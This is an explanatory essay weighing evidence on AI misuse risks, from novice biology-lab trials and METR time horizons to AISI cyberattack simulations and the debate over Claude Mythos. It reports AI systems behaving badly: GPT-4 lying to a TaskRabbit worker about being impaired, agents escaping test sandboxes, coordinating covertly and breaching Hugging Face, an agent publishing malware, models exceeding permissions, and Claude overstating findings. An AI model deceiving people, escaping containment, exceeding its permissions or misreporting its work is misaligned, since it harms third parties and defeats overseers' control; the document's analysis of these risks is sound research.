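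The 28% came from a study led by Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, then at Scale AI, and published in February 2026. Novices worked on eight sets of biology tasks on a computer, and those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The essay *Novice Uplift?* objects that this ratio hides low scores. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so novices with models still failed about five times in six. The objection is fair, but the ratio also matters because quadrupling one probability in a chain quadruples the product, even if that probability starts low. The increase was also much larger than the effect found in the 2024 trials.

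### A trial in a physical laboratory

The first large test of how well novices could do physical laboratory work appeared in the same month. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The volunteers worked individually in a laboratory near Boston for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

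The work imitated the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus that doesn't cause disease. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Volunteers had goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had made them.

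| Share who succeeded | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Three core tasks, as assumed in planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Three core tasks, as forecast by experts and practised forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Three core tasks, result | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Cell culture alone, result | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Cell culture alone, among those who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

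The forecasters overestimated the success rates of both groups, and they were especially wrong about the difference. They expected models to more than double the success rate, but slightly fewer people succeeded with models than without them. A METR staff member helped run the trial, and METR reported that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing the result.

The models helped with some of the work. Volunteers who had them succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner than those who didn't. Hong and colleagues also divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like and how to hold a pipette. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping,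 while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

### What nine successes can show

Only nine of the 153 volunteers finished the core sequence, so the main comparison is very fragile. One more success in the models group would have tied the groups, and two more would have put that group ahead. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a commentary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, explains this fragility with the same multiplication as above. Volunteers had to succeed at all three tasks, which left so few that one or two lucky ones could change the result.

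Hong and colleagues calculated how likely a trial of this size was to detect a real effect. If the models had doubled a volunteer's odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If they had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%. The trial could therefore easily have missed a moderate benefit.

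The researchers also combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after the main analysis. They estimated that language models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely) to 2.62. Anyone who predicted that the models of mid-2025 would bring novices a tenfold improvement was very probably wrong, but a prediction of 50% may well have been right.

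A 1.4-fold gain at each of three independent steps would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.7. Hong and colleagues estimated a gain of only 1.32-fold for the whole core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. One likely reason is that the steps were not independent, since an able person tends to do well at all of them.

The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests. Nobody had to combine the separate tasks into one project or deliver anything. But the trial may also have understated how much the models could help. Volunteers could use them only during sessions, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture, though pictures might have helped with troubleshooting. An attacker might also practise for longer than the trial's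 eight weeks.

### Bad advice or clumsy hands

Many people took the result as confirmation that tacit knowledge is the main obstacle. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the data and complicates that conclusion. The three worked with others at SecureBio and RAND to read the volunteers' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. They concentrated on a step that needed no manual skill, choosing which pieces of DNA to join and by what method.

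Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the models group as choosing the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) completed the assembly task, so the difficulty appeared to be with the physical lab work. But many had asked for several pieces of DNA, and only some of the pieces were right. The notebooks showed that 27 people used the wrong pieces in their final attempt, including four whom the original analysis had already counted as wrong. Another four had the right pieces but used the wrong method. That left 29 of the 56 who could have succeeded, and the 12 who did were 41% of that group.

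Nobody can know whether the others would have failed later anyway. The 29 may also have been the most careful or able people in the group, in which case the rest would have done worse than 41%. Still, the reanalysis puts some of the blame on the models' mistakes rather than the volunteers' inexperience. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, had also noticed that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

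A better chatbot will help novices only a little if they fail because they are clumsy, but it may help a great deal if they fail because they got bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held the volunteers back, and that they cope better with badly worded questions. These improvements are a good reason not to apply the 2025 result to the models of late 2026, though better advice about one step does not prove that novices would now finish the sequence.

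As of early November 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. This is partly because models change quickly. The leading companies released four new ones while the 2025 trial was running, and METR has called for trials about every six months. Such trials would be affordable, since Active Site's cost $1.9 million, less than METR's figure for one written set of biology questions. METR thinks the main shortage is of people who can run them.

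### Thresholds and precautions

Developers had to decide what to do before any of these results were available. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model could significantly help people with a basic technical education, which was its capability threshold, but it could no longer rule this out. In July OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI also said it lacked definitive evidence that the agent could do this. Google tightened its precautions that year as well.

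The trial's result suggests that the danger was smaller than the written tests had led many experts to believe, but it does not show that these decisions were mistaken. The companies were asking whether they could rule out serious help to novices, and the trial's interval was too wide for them to do so. The three companies had relied on similar tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, so their decisions were not three independent findings of danger.

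METR argues that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, because good filters take months to develop and they improve with use. The main drawback is that filters can block scientists' legitimate questions. Crude filters could do considerable harm this way, and SFist reports that some researchers fear restrictions would slow medical discoveries.

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", a stronger statement than that it couldn't rule something out. But it judged that the model had not crossed its next threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. The statement is compatible with the findings of the 2025 trial, because it was about groups with money and skilled staff, while the trial tested novices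 working alone.

No published trial lets outsiders check Anthropic's claim. Teams of experts are harder to recruit than students, as METR points out, and a realistic test of what they could do with a model would itself be dangerous. Well-resourced groups start with more knowledge, since they can hire biologists. But they are also better able to obtain materials and carry out the work, so they are more likely to make use of any knowledge a model adds.

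### Amodei's forecast

In July 2023, Amodei told the Senate that some steps in a biological attack required knowledge that people could not get from Google or textbooks. Models could supply some of that knowledge at the time, but incompletely and unreliably. He saw a "substantial risk" that, without appropriate safeguards from developers and governments, models would supply all the missing pieces within two to three years, enabling many more people to carry out a large attack.

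He was largely right about where the models' ability was heading. By 2025 they were outscoring virologists on questions about practical laboratory work, and by late 2026 people could download models that did so.

Two years after Amodei spoke, however, his forecast had not come true for novices. The laboratory trial, which ran from June to August 2025, used leading models without their filters. Those models did not supply all the missing pieces and frequently supplied wrong ones. The evidence at three years is incomplete. Anthropic's statement about Mythos 5 came a month before the deadline, but it concerned well-resourced groups, whereas Amodei had warned about models widening the range of people who could attack. Without a trial of novices using 2026 models, nobody can say whether that range had widened by July 2026.

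The publication Transformer reported early in 2026 that no AI-enabled biological attack had taken place, but that doesn't settle the matter either. Amodei's forecast was about what models could do without safeguards, and the leading developers had added them. Open-weight models weaken this defence, though few capable people want to commit mass murder, whatever models exist.

The fairest judgment is that his prediction was too early at the short end of its range and is unproven at the long end. Whether he was also overconfident depends on what he meant by "substantial". In a 2026 essay that Transformer quotes, he warned that if many malicious people had an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it". The quoted warning includes no date, so it is harder to check than his warning to the Senate.

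### Attackers who consulted chatbots

The known cases of attackers who used chatbots involve conventional explosives. On 1 January 2025 a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in Las Vegas, slightly injuring seven people, and died at the scene. The Las Vegas police said he had used ChatGPT while planning, and Sheriff Kevin McMahill said it was the first case he knew of in the United States of someone using ChatGPT to help build a device. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given him information that was already public and had warned him against harmful or illegal activity.

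In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. Federal investigators said in a criminal complaint against an alleged accomplice that the bomber had used an AI chat program to look for information about explosives.

These cases show that violent people consult chatbots, which was still a guess in 2023, but they don't show that chatbots made them more capable of causing harm. People built bombs from published information long before language models, and the police in Las Vegas did not say that the soldier would have failed without ChatGPT. To establish that, investigators would need to know what he had tried first or where he was stuck.

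Such cases probably understate how often attackers use chatbots, because the police learn of it only when they recover a device or an account. They may never hear of someone who gives up after a refusal. There is even less evidence about biological weapons. In October 2026, Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* stated that there was no public evidence of an agent starting a biological weapons project, obtaining materials for one or releasing a pathogen. Britain nevertheless set up an AI Biosecurity Lab that autumn with £100 million of public funding, and OpenAI and Anthropic committed up to £200 million more.

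## Models that act compared with models that answer

Nearly every test described so far produced text that a person then had to use. A propagandist with a good article still needed accounts to post it from, and the volunteers in the laboratory near Boston still had to keep the cells alive. An agent can do some of that work itself. The mild consequences of GPT-2 and GPT-3 are therefore a poor guide to what agents can do, and warnings about agents need separate evidence.

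### What changes when a model acts

The natural baseline for a model that answers questions is a search engine. An agent competes with skilled labour, so its baseline is what someone could get done by hiring a professional. A person who wants to break into a company's network but doesn't know how could already try to hire a hacker, but hackers are expensive and hard to find, and they may refuse or go to the police. An agent's uplift is probably small for a government that already employs hackers, but potentially large for someone who could never have recruited one.

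Agents cost money too. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives OpenAI's figures for its own researchers. In October 2026 the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent work a day at OpenAI's listed prices, and agents did 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives very roughly $420 for eight hours of an agent's work. Most security specialists in rich countries charge more than that, but the expense would still matter to an amateur criminal.

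An agent also carries out the work itself, the stage where most volunteers in the laboratory trial got stuck. When it writes software, it can test the result at once, so it may lose only a minute to a mistake that would delay a novice by two weeks. This advantage applies only to work a computer can do. An agent can't pipette, so it helps much more with hacking than with making a biological weapon.

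Finally, an agent given a harmless task may do damage that no user intended while completing it. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't prevent this, because the request was harmless. When a model only answers, somebody usually has to act on the answer before anyone gets hurt, although cases like Adam Raine's show that a conversation can be dangerous to the person having it.

Such behaviour is also hard to find in advance. IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that nearly all the severe incidents with Claude Mythos Preview involved earlier internal versions. But Anthropic acknowledged that the most worrying behaviour appeared only after its staff began using the model under monitoring, and that long tasks on a network were hard to test beforehand.

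### GPT-4's failed test

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI considered whether it could act as a harmful agent. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose testing team later became METR, connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and hand work to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know whether this agent could start with a rented computer and a little money, then earn more, set up further copies and make itself harder to shut down. The tasks included sending a phishing message to a particular person and installing another language model on a new server. OpenAI reported in the system card that GPT-4 was "ineffective" at the project as a whole.

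In one episode, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs, for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The reply was unsettling, but it was one step in a larger task that the model failed to complete.

ARC's test was limited because it used early versions of GPT-4 without extra training for these tasks. OpenAI acknowledged that the released version was better in some relevant ways. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues ran a fuller study of four simple agents, which could complete only the easiest tasks. OpenAI's other testers found GPT-4 similarly weak at hacking. It could explain some flaws in short programs but was poor at turning those flaws into working attacks.

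OpenAI didn't overstate what GPT-4 could do on its own. It called the risk of a model copying itself "speculative" and thought sufficiently advanced systems might be able to do this.

### From minutes to days

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gives a reason to measure agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, since they often seem to have the knowledge for each step but to fail at stringing the steps together. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the technical paper on the same research, proposed the 50% time horizon as such a measure.

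METR pays professionals with about five years' experience, on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve of the form

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a task takes a person and $\beta$ describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is $h$, because the formula gives exactly one half when $t=h$.

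| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

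METR (2026) published the first four figures in January, corrected an error in March that had inflated some recent values by up to about a fifth, and added Mythos Preview in May. On its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because too few of them are hard. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those.

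Sixteen hours is about 270 times as long as three and a half minutes, which is eight doublings in a little over three years. The exact values are uncertain. In its note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans might make the best models' horizons about 30% too high, and it could not rule out an error anywhere from zero to 60%. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in those times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error of that size would matter when comparing two recent models but would hardly affect a comparison with GPT-4.

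A 16-hour horizon refers to how long a task would take a person. Agents are usually several times faster when they succeed. The figure doesn't extend to every job that takes a person two days, because METR uses self-contained tasks that a program can score and compares the agents with someone new to the project. Horizons also vary greatly by subject. In its note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which the agent has to look at a screen and use a computer as a person would.

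### Benchmarks and real work

METR released a new version of its measurements on 20 November 2026, with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

The models did much worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems and that its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. In the full title of METR's update, which begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that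 these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

Agents also do worse in ordinary jobs than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. If 46% is typical of tasks of about three hours, the 50% horizon on this work is under three hours, compared with about 40 hours for similar models on METR's tasks. OpenAI cautioned that its staff may have changed the mix of tasks they gave to agents, so the rate of improvement is uncertain. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) of the research organisation Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

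In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam concludes from data like OpenAI's that forecasts based on METR's chart badly overestimate what agents can do. He argues that automated scoring favours clear-cut tasks over messy real work, and that the gap between forecast and reality is widening.

His argument is strong against predictions that agents will soon replace most office workers, but weaker as reassurance about hacking. An agent attacking a computer can usually tell at once whether it got in, so hacking is more like METR's tasks than choosing a research direction is. Reliability also matters less to an attacker than to an employer, because an agent that breaks into only one computer in three can keep trying others, while an agent that gets half of a company's accounts wrong is unusable.

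### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested AI models' hacking ability since 2023. Some of its tests are single challenges, in which a model must find and use a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

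AISI also built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all of them, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial site.

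By May, AISI had tested a newer version of the same model. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. In November 2025, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could do was doubling every eight months, and in February it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster estimate. AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

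The simulated networks were easier targets than most real ones because they had no active defenders, lacked common security tools, and didn't penalize models for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access to the network. It drew no conclusion about whether the model could break into well-defended ones. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* goes slightly further and reports that the model can't reliably attack hardened networks, but AISI had not tested any.

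### What agents have done outside simulations

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. The attackers succeeded in a few cases. Claude sometimes overstated what it had found, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic did not name the victims or estimate the damage, and outsiders have little evidence beyond its account.

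This was misuse by a well-funded group, of the kind the early warnings described. But the group used the model to carry out intrusions, which none of the warnings from 2019 and 2020 mentioned.

The largest known breach by agents involved no malicious user. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of an unreleased research model and of GPT-5.6 Sol, with some safeguards switched off. The agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models. OpenAI called their actions "unintended" and attributed them to the models' attempts to solve the test. METR estimated that about 1,200 supposedly separate agents had found a way to exchange messages and that about 700 joined the attack. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) includes METR's cautions that some of the activity had gone unrecorded and that METR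 had used other AI agents to help read the logs.

The agents did limited damage. According to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and reached private files and passwords. They also caused an outage in OpenAI's own research systems. Hugging Face reported that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets, apparently related to the type of test they were taking, and that other customers' models and data were unaffected. Cross (2026) writes in *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* that the company had to rebuild about a third of its systems. If that figure is right, repairs accounted for most of the cost.

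Anthropic disclosed a similar failure in July. Its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. In one test, a Claude Mythos 5 agent published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. The agent also got into a security company's systems.

On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and what his office describes as at least 80 incidents. That figure does not mean 80 successful attacks, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes, and no court has yet tested the claims. According to the complaint, on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent left its isolated environment during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems allegedly detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours.

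OpenAI also built a test of whether a model facing a very hard task will exceed its permissions. The *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so at a rate of 48%, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. This may be a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the test around an incident it already understood, and the September episode suggests that the company had not solved the problem for every model it was training.

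In 2019 OpenAI searched for misuse of GPT-2 and found no strong evidence of any. In 2026, by contrast, investigators could trace specific intrusions to specific models and count the machines involved. Nobody has reported deaths or a collapse of essential services from these breaches, so they support warnings of catastrophe much less than warnings that agents can break into real companies.

### Whether Mythos was a leap

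Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes "a striking leap" in its scores on many tests, and Anthropic claimed that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, some of them in every major operating system and web browser. Several critics thought the technical claims were exaggerated. (Whether Anthropic had commercial reasons for restricting the model is a separate question.)

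Gary Marcus, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, objected that the model had an easier task than a real attacker would, with an important protection turned off. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, cites a similar finding about its attack on the Firefox browser. AISI's tests largely support this objection. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who compared the simulation to a footballer scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. The Hugging Face breach involved other models, so it doesn't establish what Mythos Preview could have done in April. But it shows that by July agents could break into a working company, which makes the objection much less reassuring about agents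 in general.

Marcus and Newport also argued that smaller models could do much of the same work. They relied heavily on an experiment by the security company AISLE, in which eight existing models all identified a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as an achievement to find. Newport separately cited the head of Hugging Face, but a reader commented under his essay that this was the same experiment. The reader also quoted AISLE's caveat that it had given the models the faulty code directly, often with hints, whereas a model working alone has to find that code in the rest of the program. AISLE had already argued that a well-designed system around a small model would narrow the search in the same way. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

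In *Claude Mythos Is Mostly "Marketing Hype"*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier also considers many smaller models just as capable. AISI's results give some reason to doubt this for long attacks. AISI ran several leading closed models on The Last Ones, and only Mythos Preview had finished it by April. Small open-weight models would probably have done worse, but AISI's published comparison did not include them.

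The critics' best point was that progress had been gradual. Newport notes that Claude Opus 4.6 had already found over 500 previously unknown flaws, and that Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on a well-known cybersecurity test, compared with 66.6% for Opus 4.6. AISI's results on single challenges also support him. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* reports that Mythos Preview completed over 85% of the apprentice-level challenges, about as many as other leading models.

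However, small gains at each step multiply over a long attack, as they do over the steps in making a biological weapon. Suppose that the 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and independent, and that an agent had one try at each. To complete the sequence 3 times in 10, it would need to succeed at about 96.3% of the steps; to complete it 6 times in 10, it would need about 98.4%. The difference would barely show in a test of single steps. The real steps are not equally hard or independent, but the same effect explains how Mythos Preview can be a modest improvement on short tests and a large one on long attacks.

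Gregory Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability*, arguing that neither "big leap" nor "small increment" has a clear meaning because there is no scale on which each point represents the same gain in ability. Test scores can show which model is better, but not how much better. On this view, it is more useful to ask what a model can do that earlier ones could not. In April, AISI identified one such ability, completing a 32-step attack.

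Heidy Khlaaf, an expert on AI and cybersecurity, made a different objection in a thread that Marcus recommended in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* She complained that Anthropic had not published a false-positive rate, meaning how often the model reports a flaw that isn't there. If nine in ten reports are false and each takes an engineer an hour to check, finding a thousand real flaws takes 10,000 hours. Outsiders could not work out the rate themselves because Anthropic had disclosed only a fraction of what it said the model had found.

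AISI's tests do not fill this gap. A model passes them by retrieving the hidden text or taking over the network, so false reports do not help it pass, but AISI did not publish how many the model made. Khlaaf's objection therefore still applies to Anthropic's count of flaws and to its promise that the model would help defenders. It is a weaker reason to discount the danger from attackers, who can test a suspected flaw on their own copy of a program and need only one that works.

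The critics were right that Anthropic's evidence in April did not justify panic about power grids, but they were too quick to infer from short tests that little had changed.

### Whether later dangers vindicate early warnings

Some people now defend the warnings of 2019 and 2020 by pointing to what agents did in 2026. Whether that evidence supports a particular warning depends on what the warning was about.

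It fails for claims about GPT-2 or GPT-3 themselves. Suppose that someone said in 2019 that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release. The breach at Hugging Face is evidence for that claim only if it was more likely to happen in a world where GPT-2 was dangerous than in one where GPT-2 was harmless:

$$\frac{P(\text{agents breach a company in 2026}\mid\text{GPT-2 dangerous})}{P(\text{agents breach a company in 2026}\mid\text{GPT-2 harmless})}\approx 1$$

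Developers would have gone on to build agents whether or not the harms of early language models were overstated, so the fact that they did is little evidence either way. The relevant evidence is GPT-2's own record after its full release, and no one has traced serious harm to that model.

The defence works better for warnings about future models. OpenAI in 2019 and Brown and colleagues in 2020 both expected the dangers to grow as models improved. The dangers did grow, so the people who dismissed language models as a harmless novelty in 2019 were wrong about where the technology was heading.

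Early forecasts deserve more credit where they named a particular harm, because it is fairly easy to predict that a technology will become more dangerous. None of the forecasts from 2019 and 2020 mentioned agents that break into companies during a test. Weidinger and colleagues came closer in 2021, when they feared that coding tools might write harmful programs largely on their own. The GPT-4 system card came closest by describing a test of whether a model could act without supervision. OpenAI can reasonably claim some foresight for that test, particularly since it reported that GPT-4 had failed.

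Someone could still defend staged release as practice for later models. Developers had to learn how to hold a model back and share it with selected partners, and mistakes would do less harm with GPT-2 than with a model that could attack a network. But this argument would justify the precaution even if GPT-2 was harmless, so it doesn't show that GPT-2 was dangerous. Practicing on GPT-2 also had a downside if Clark is right that holding it back provoked imitators.

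People also make the opposite mistake of treating GPT-2's harmlessness as evidence that Mythos Preview was harmless too. The article *Mythical monster* (2026) recalls that Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, had wanted to give the world time to prepare for GPT-2, and that far more powerful models followed without disaster. It then allows that he might be right this time. When outsiders have no other evidence, an earlier false alarm is a fair reason to trust a forecaster somewhat less. But by mid-April 2026 they had AISI's results, which are much better evidence about Mythos Preview than what happened with GPT-2.

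## The charge that safety warnings are marketing

When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, outsiders could not check much of what it said about the model. Several critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating, and some thought its motive was commercial, because a model that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful. Researchers had said much the same about OpenAI and GPT-2 seven years earlier.

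The accusation combines three premises:

1. *Exaggeration*: the warnings overstate the danger.
2. *Gain*: the company benefits from issuing them.
3. *Motive*: the company issues them because it benefits.

Whether a warning benefits the person giving it, whether it was given for selfish reasons, and whether it is exaggerated are separate questions, and proving one of these charges does not prove the others. A locksmith benefits from reporting a rise in burglaries, but the rise may be real. A researcher with nothing to gain can exaggerate by mistake, and a company can warn of a real danger for entirely selfish reasons.

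"Marketing" also covers three different states of mind. A company may know the danger is small and say it is large. It may also believe its own exaggeration. Its researchers want their work to matter, and their shares are worth more if it does, so they may accept evidence of a model's power too readily. Or a sincere belief may happen to be profitable, as it would for someone who feared advanced AI before having anything to sell and then found that customers trusted a worried company.

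Even a selfish motive doesn't show that a warning is false. It reduces how much a listener can learn from it, which depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{warning}\mid\text{model dangerous})}{P(\text{warning}\mid\text{model harmless})}$$

Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and an honest company warns about 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. A warning is then 9 times as likely for a dangerous model as for a harmless one, so it should raise a listener's estimate of the danger from 20% to about 69%. If the company instead warns about 60% of harmless models because it hopes for publicity, a warning is only 1.5 times as likely for a dangerous model, and the estimate should rise only to about 27%. The listener then needs other evidence, but has no reason to conclude that the model is safe.

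### The first accusations, over GPT-2

The academics whose hostility Howard described in February 2019 said that GPT-2 was nothing special, so the press shouldn't cover it, and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to generate publicity. Howard didn't work for OpenAI, though he had helped develop some of the methods that researchers were using to build such models. He agreed that GPT-2 wasn't an algorithmic leap. But he thought the critics had missed the point, because the hard part in technology is often showing that something is possible, and every layperson he had spoken to was amazed.

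Howard also gave a reason unrelated to publicity for withholding the model. In computer security, someone who finds a flaw is expected to help others prepare before publishing the details. A delay of a couple of months would likewise give people time to prepare for GPT-2. He remained undecided about whether OpenAI should release it. He thought a copy would cost about $100,000, which a foreign government could easily afford but many of the people trying to defend against its propaganda could not.

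According to the hype theory, OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because it knew that journalists would give more coverage to a dangerous AI. Lowe considered this theory in *OpenAI's GPT-2*, disclosing that he had been an intern at OpenAI in 2017 and knew some of the people involved. He accepted that OpenAI wanted journalists to write about its work, since it had given them access to GPT-2, and added that publicity probably brought a non-profit more donations. Asked how anyone could know that influence and money were not OpenAI's main aims, he answered, "we don't." He believed his former colleagues were sincere, but recognised that this was a matter of trust.

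Lowe also recounted another researcher's complaint that DeepMind could have made a similar fuss about WaveNet, its program for generating realistic speech, and had acted more responsibly by not doing so. Lowe pointed out that DeepMind had not mentioned ethics at all when it first announced WaveNet. If people treat every warning as a bid for attention, companies can best protect their reputations by saying nothing.

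The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, published articles for and against OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. Hugh Zhang, in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, thought OpenAI was right to worry about misuse but wrong to withhold the model. He compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which he said had done little damage to society because everyone knows that people can fake photographs. He also argued that open publication keeps researchers honest. He trusted OpenAI's results because of its reputation, but warned that other laboratories might make impressive claims and cite safety as a reason not to let anyone check them.

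Eric Zelikman replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. He thought the comparison with Photoshop failed because people communicate almost entirely through written and spoken language. Under the heading "Legislation Needs Hype", he defended the publicity. He thought proactive laws were essential and a model with modest dangers was a good occasion to start discussing them. He also thought that simply refusing to release the model had more emotional force than saying "We won't release this until better laws are in place", which would sound like a threat.

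Zelikman was a student at Stanford and did not speak for OpenAI, so his article is not evidence of what OpenAI intended. But it shows that someone can want a warning to attract attention for reasons other than profit. So if a company sought publicity for a warning, that is only weak evidence that it was trying to sell something.

### Criti-hype

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, argued that critics of technology often make a related mistake. They accept a seller's inflated account of what a product can do, then present the claimed abilities as a danger. He called this "criti-hype", which Raji and colleagues define in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) as criticism that "both needs and feeds on hype".

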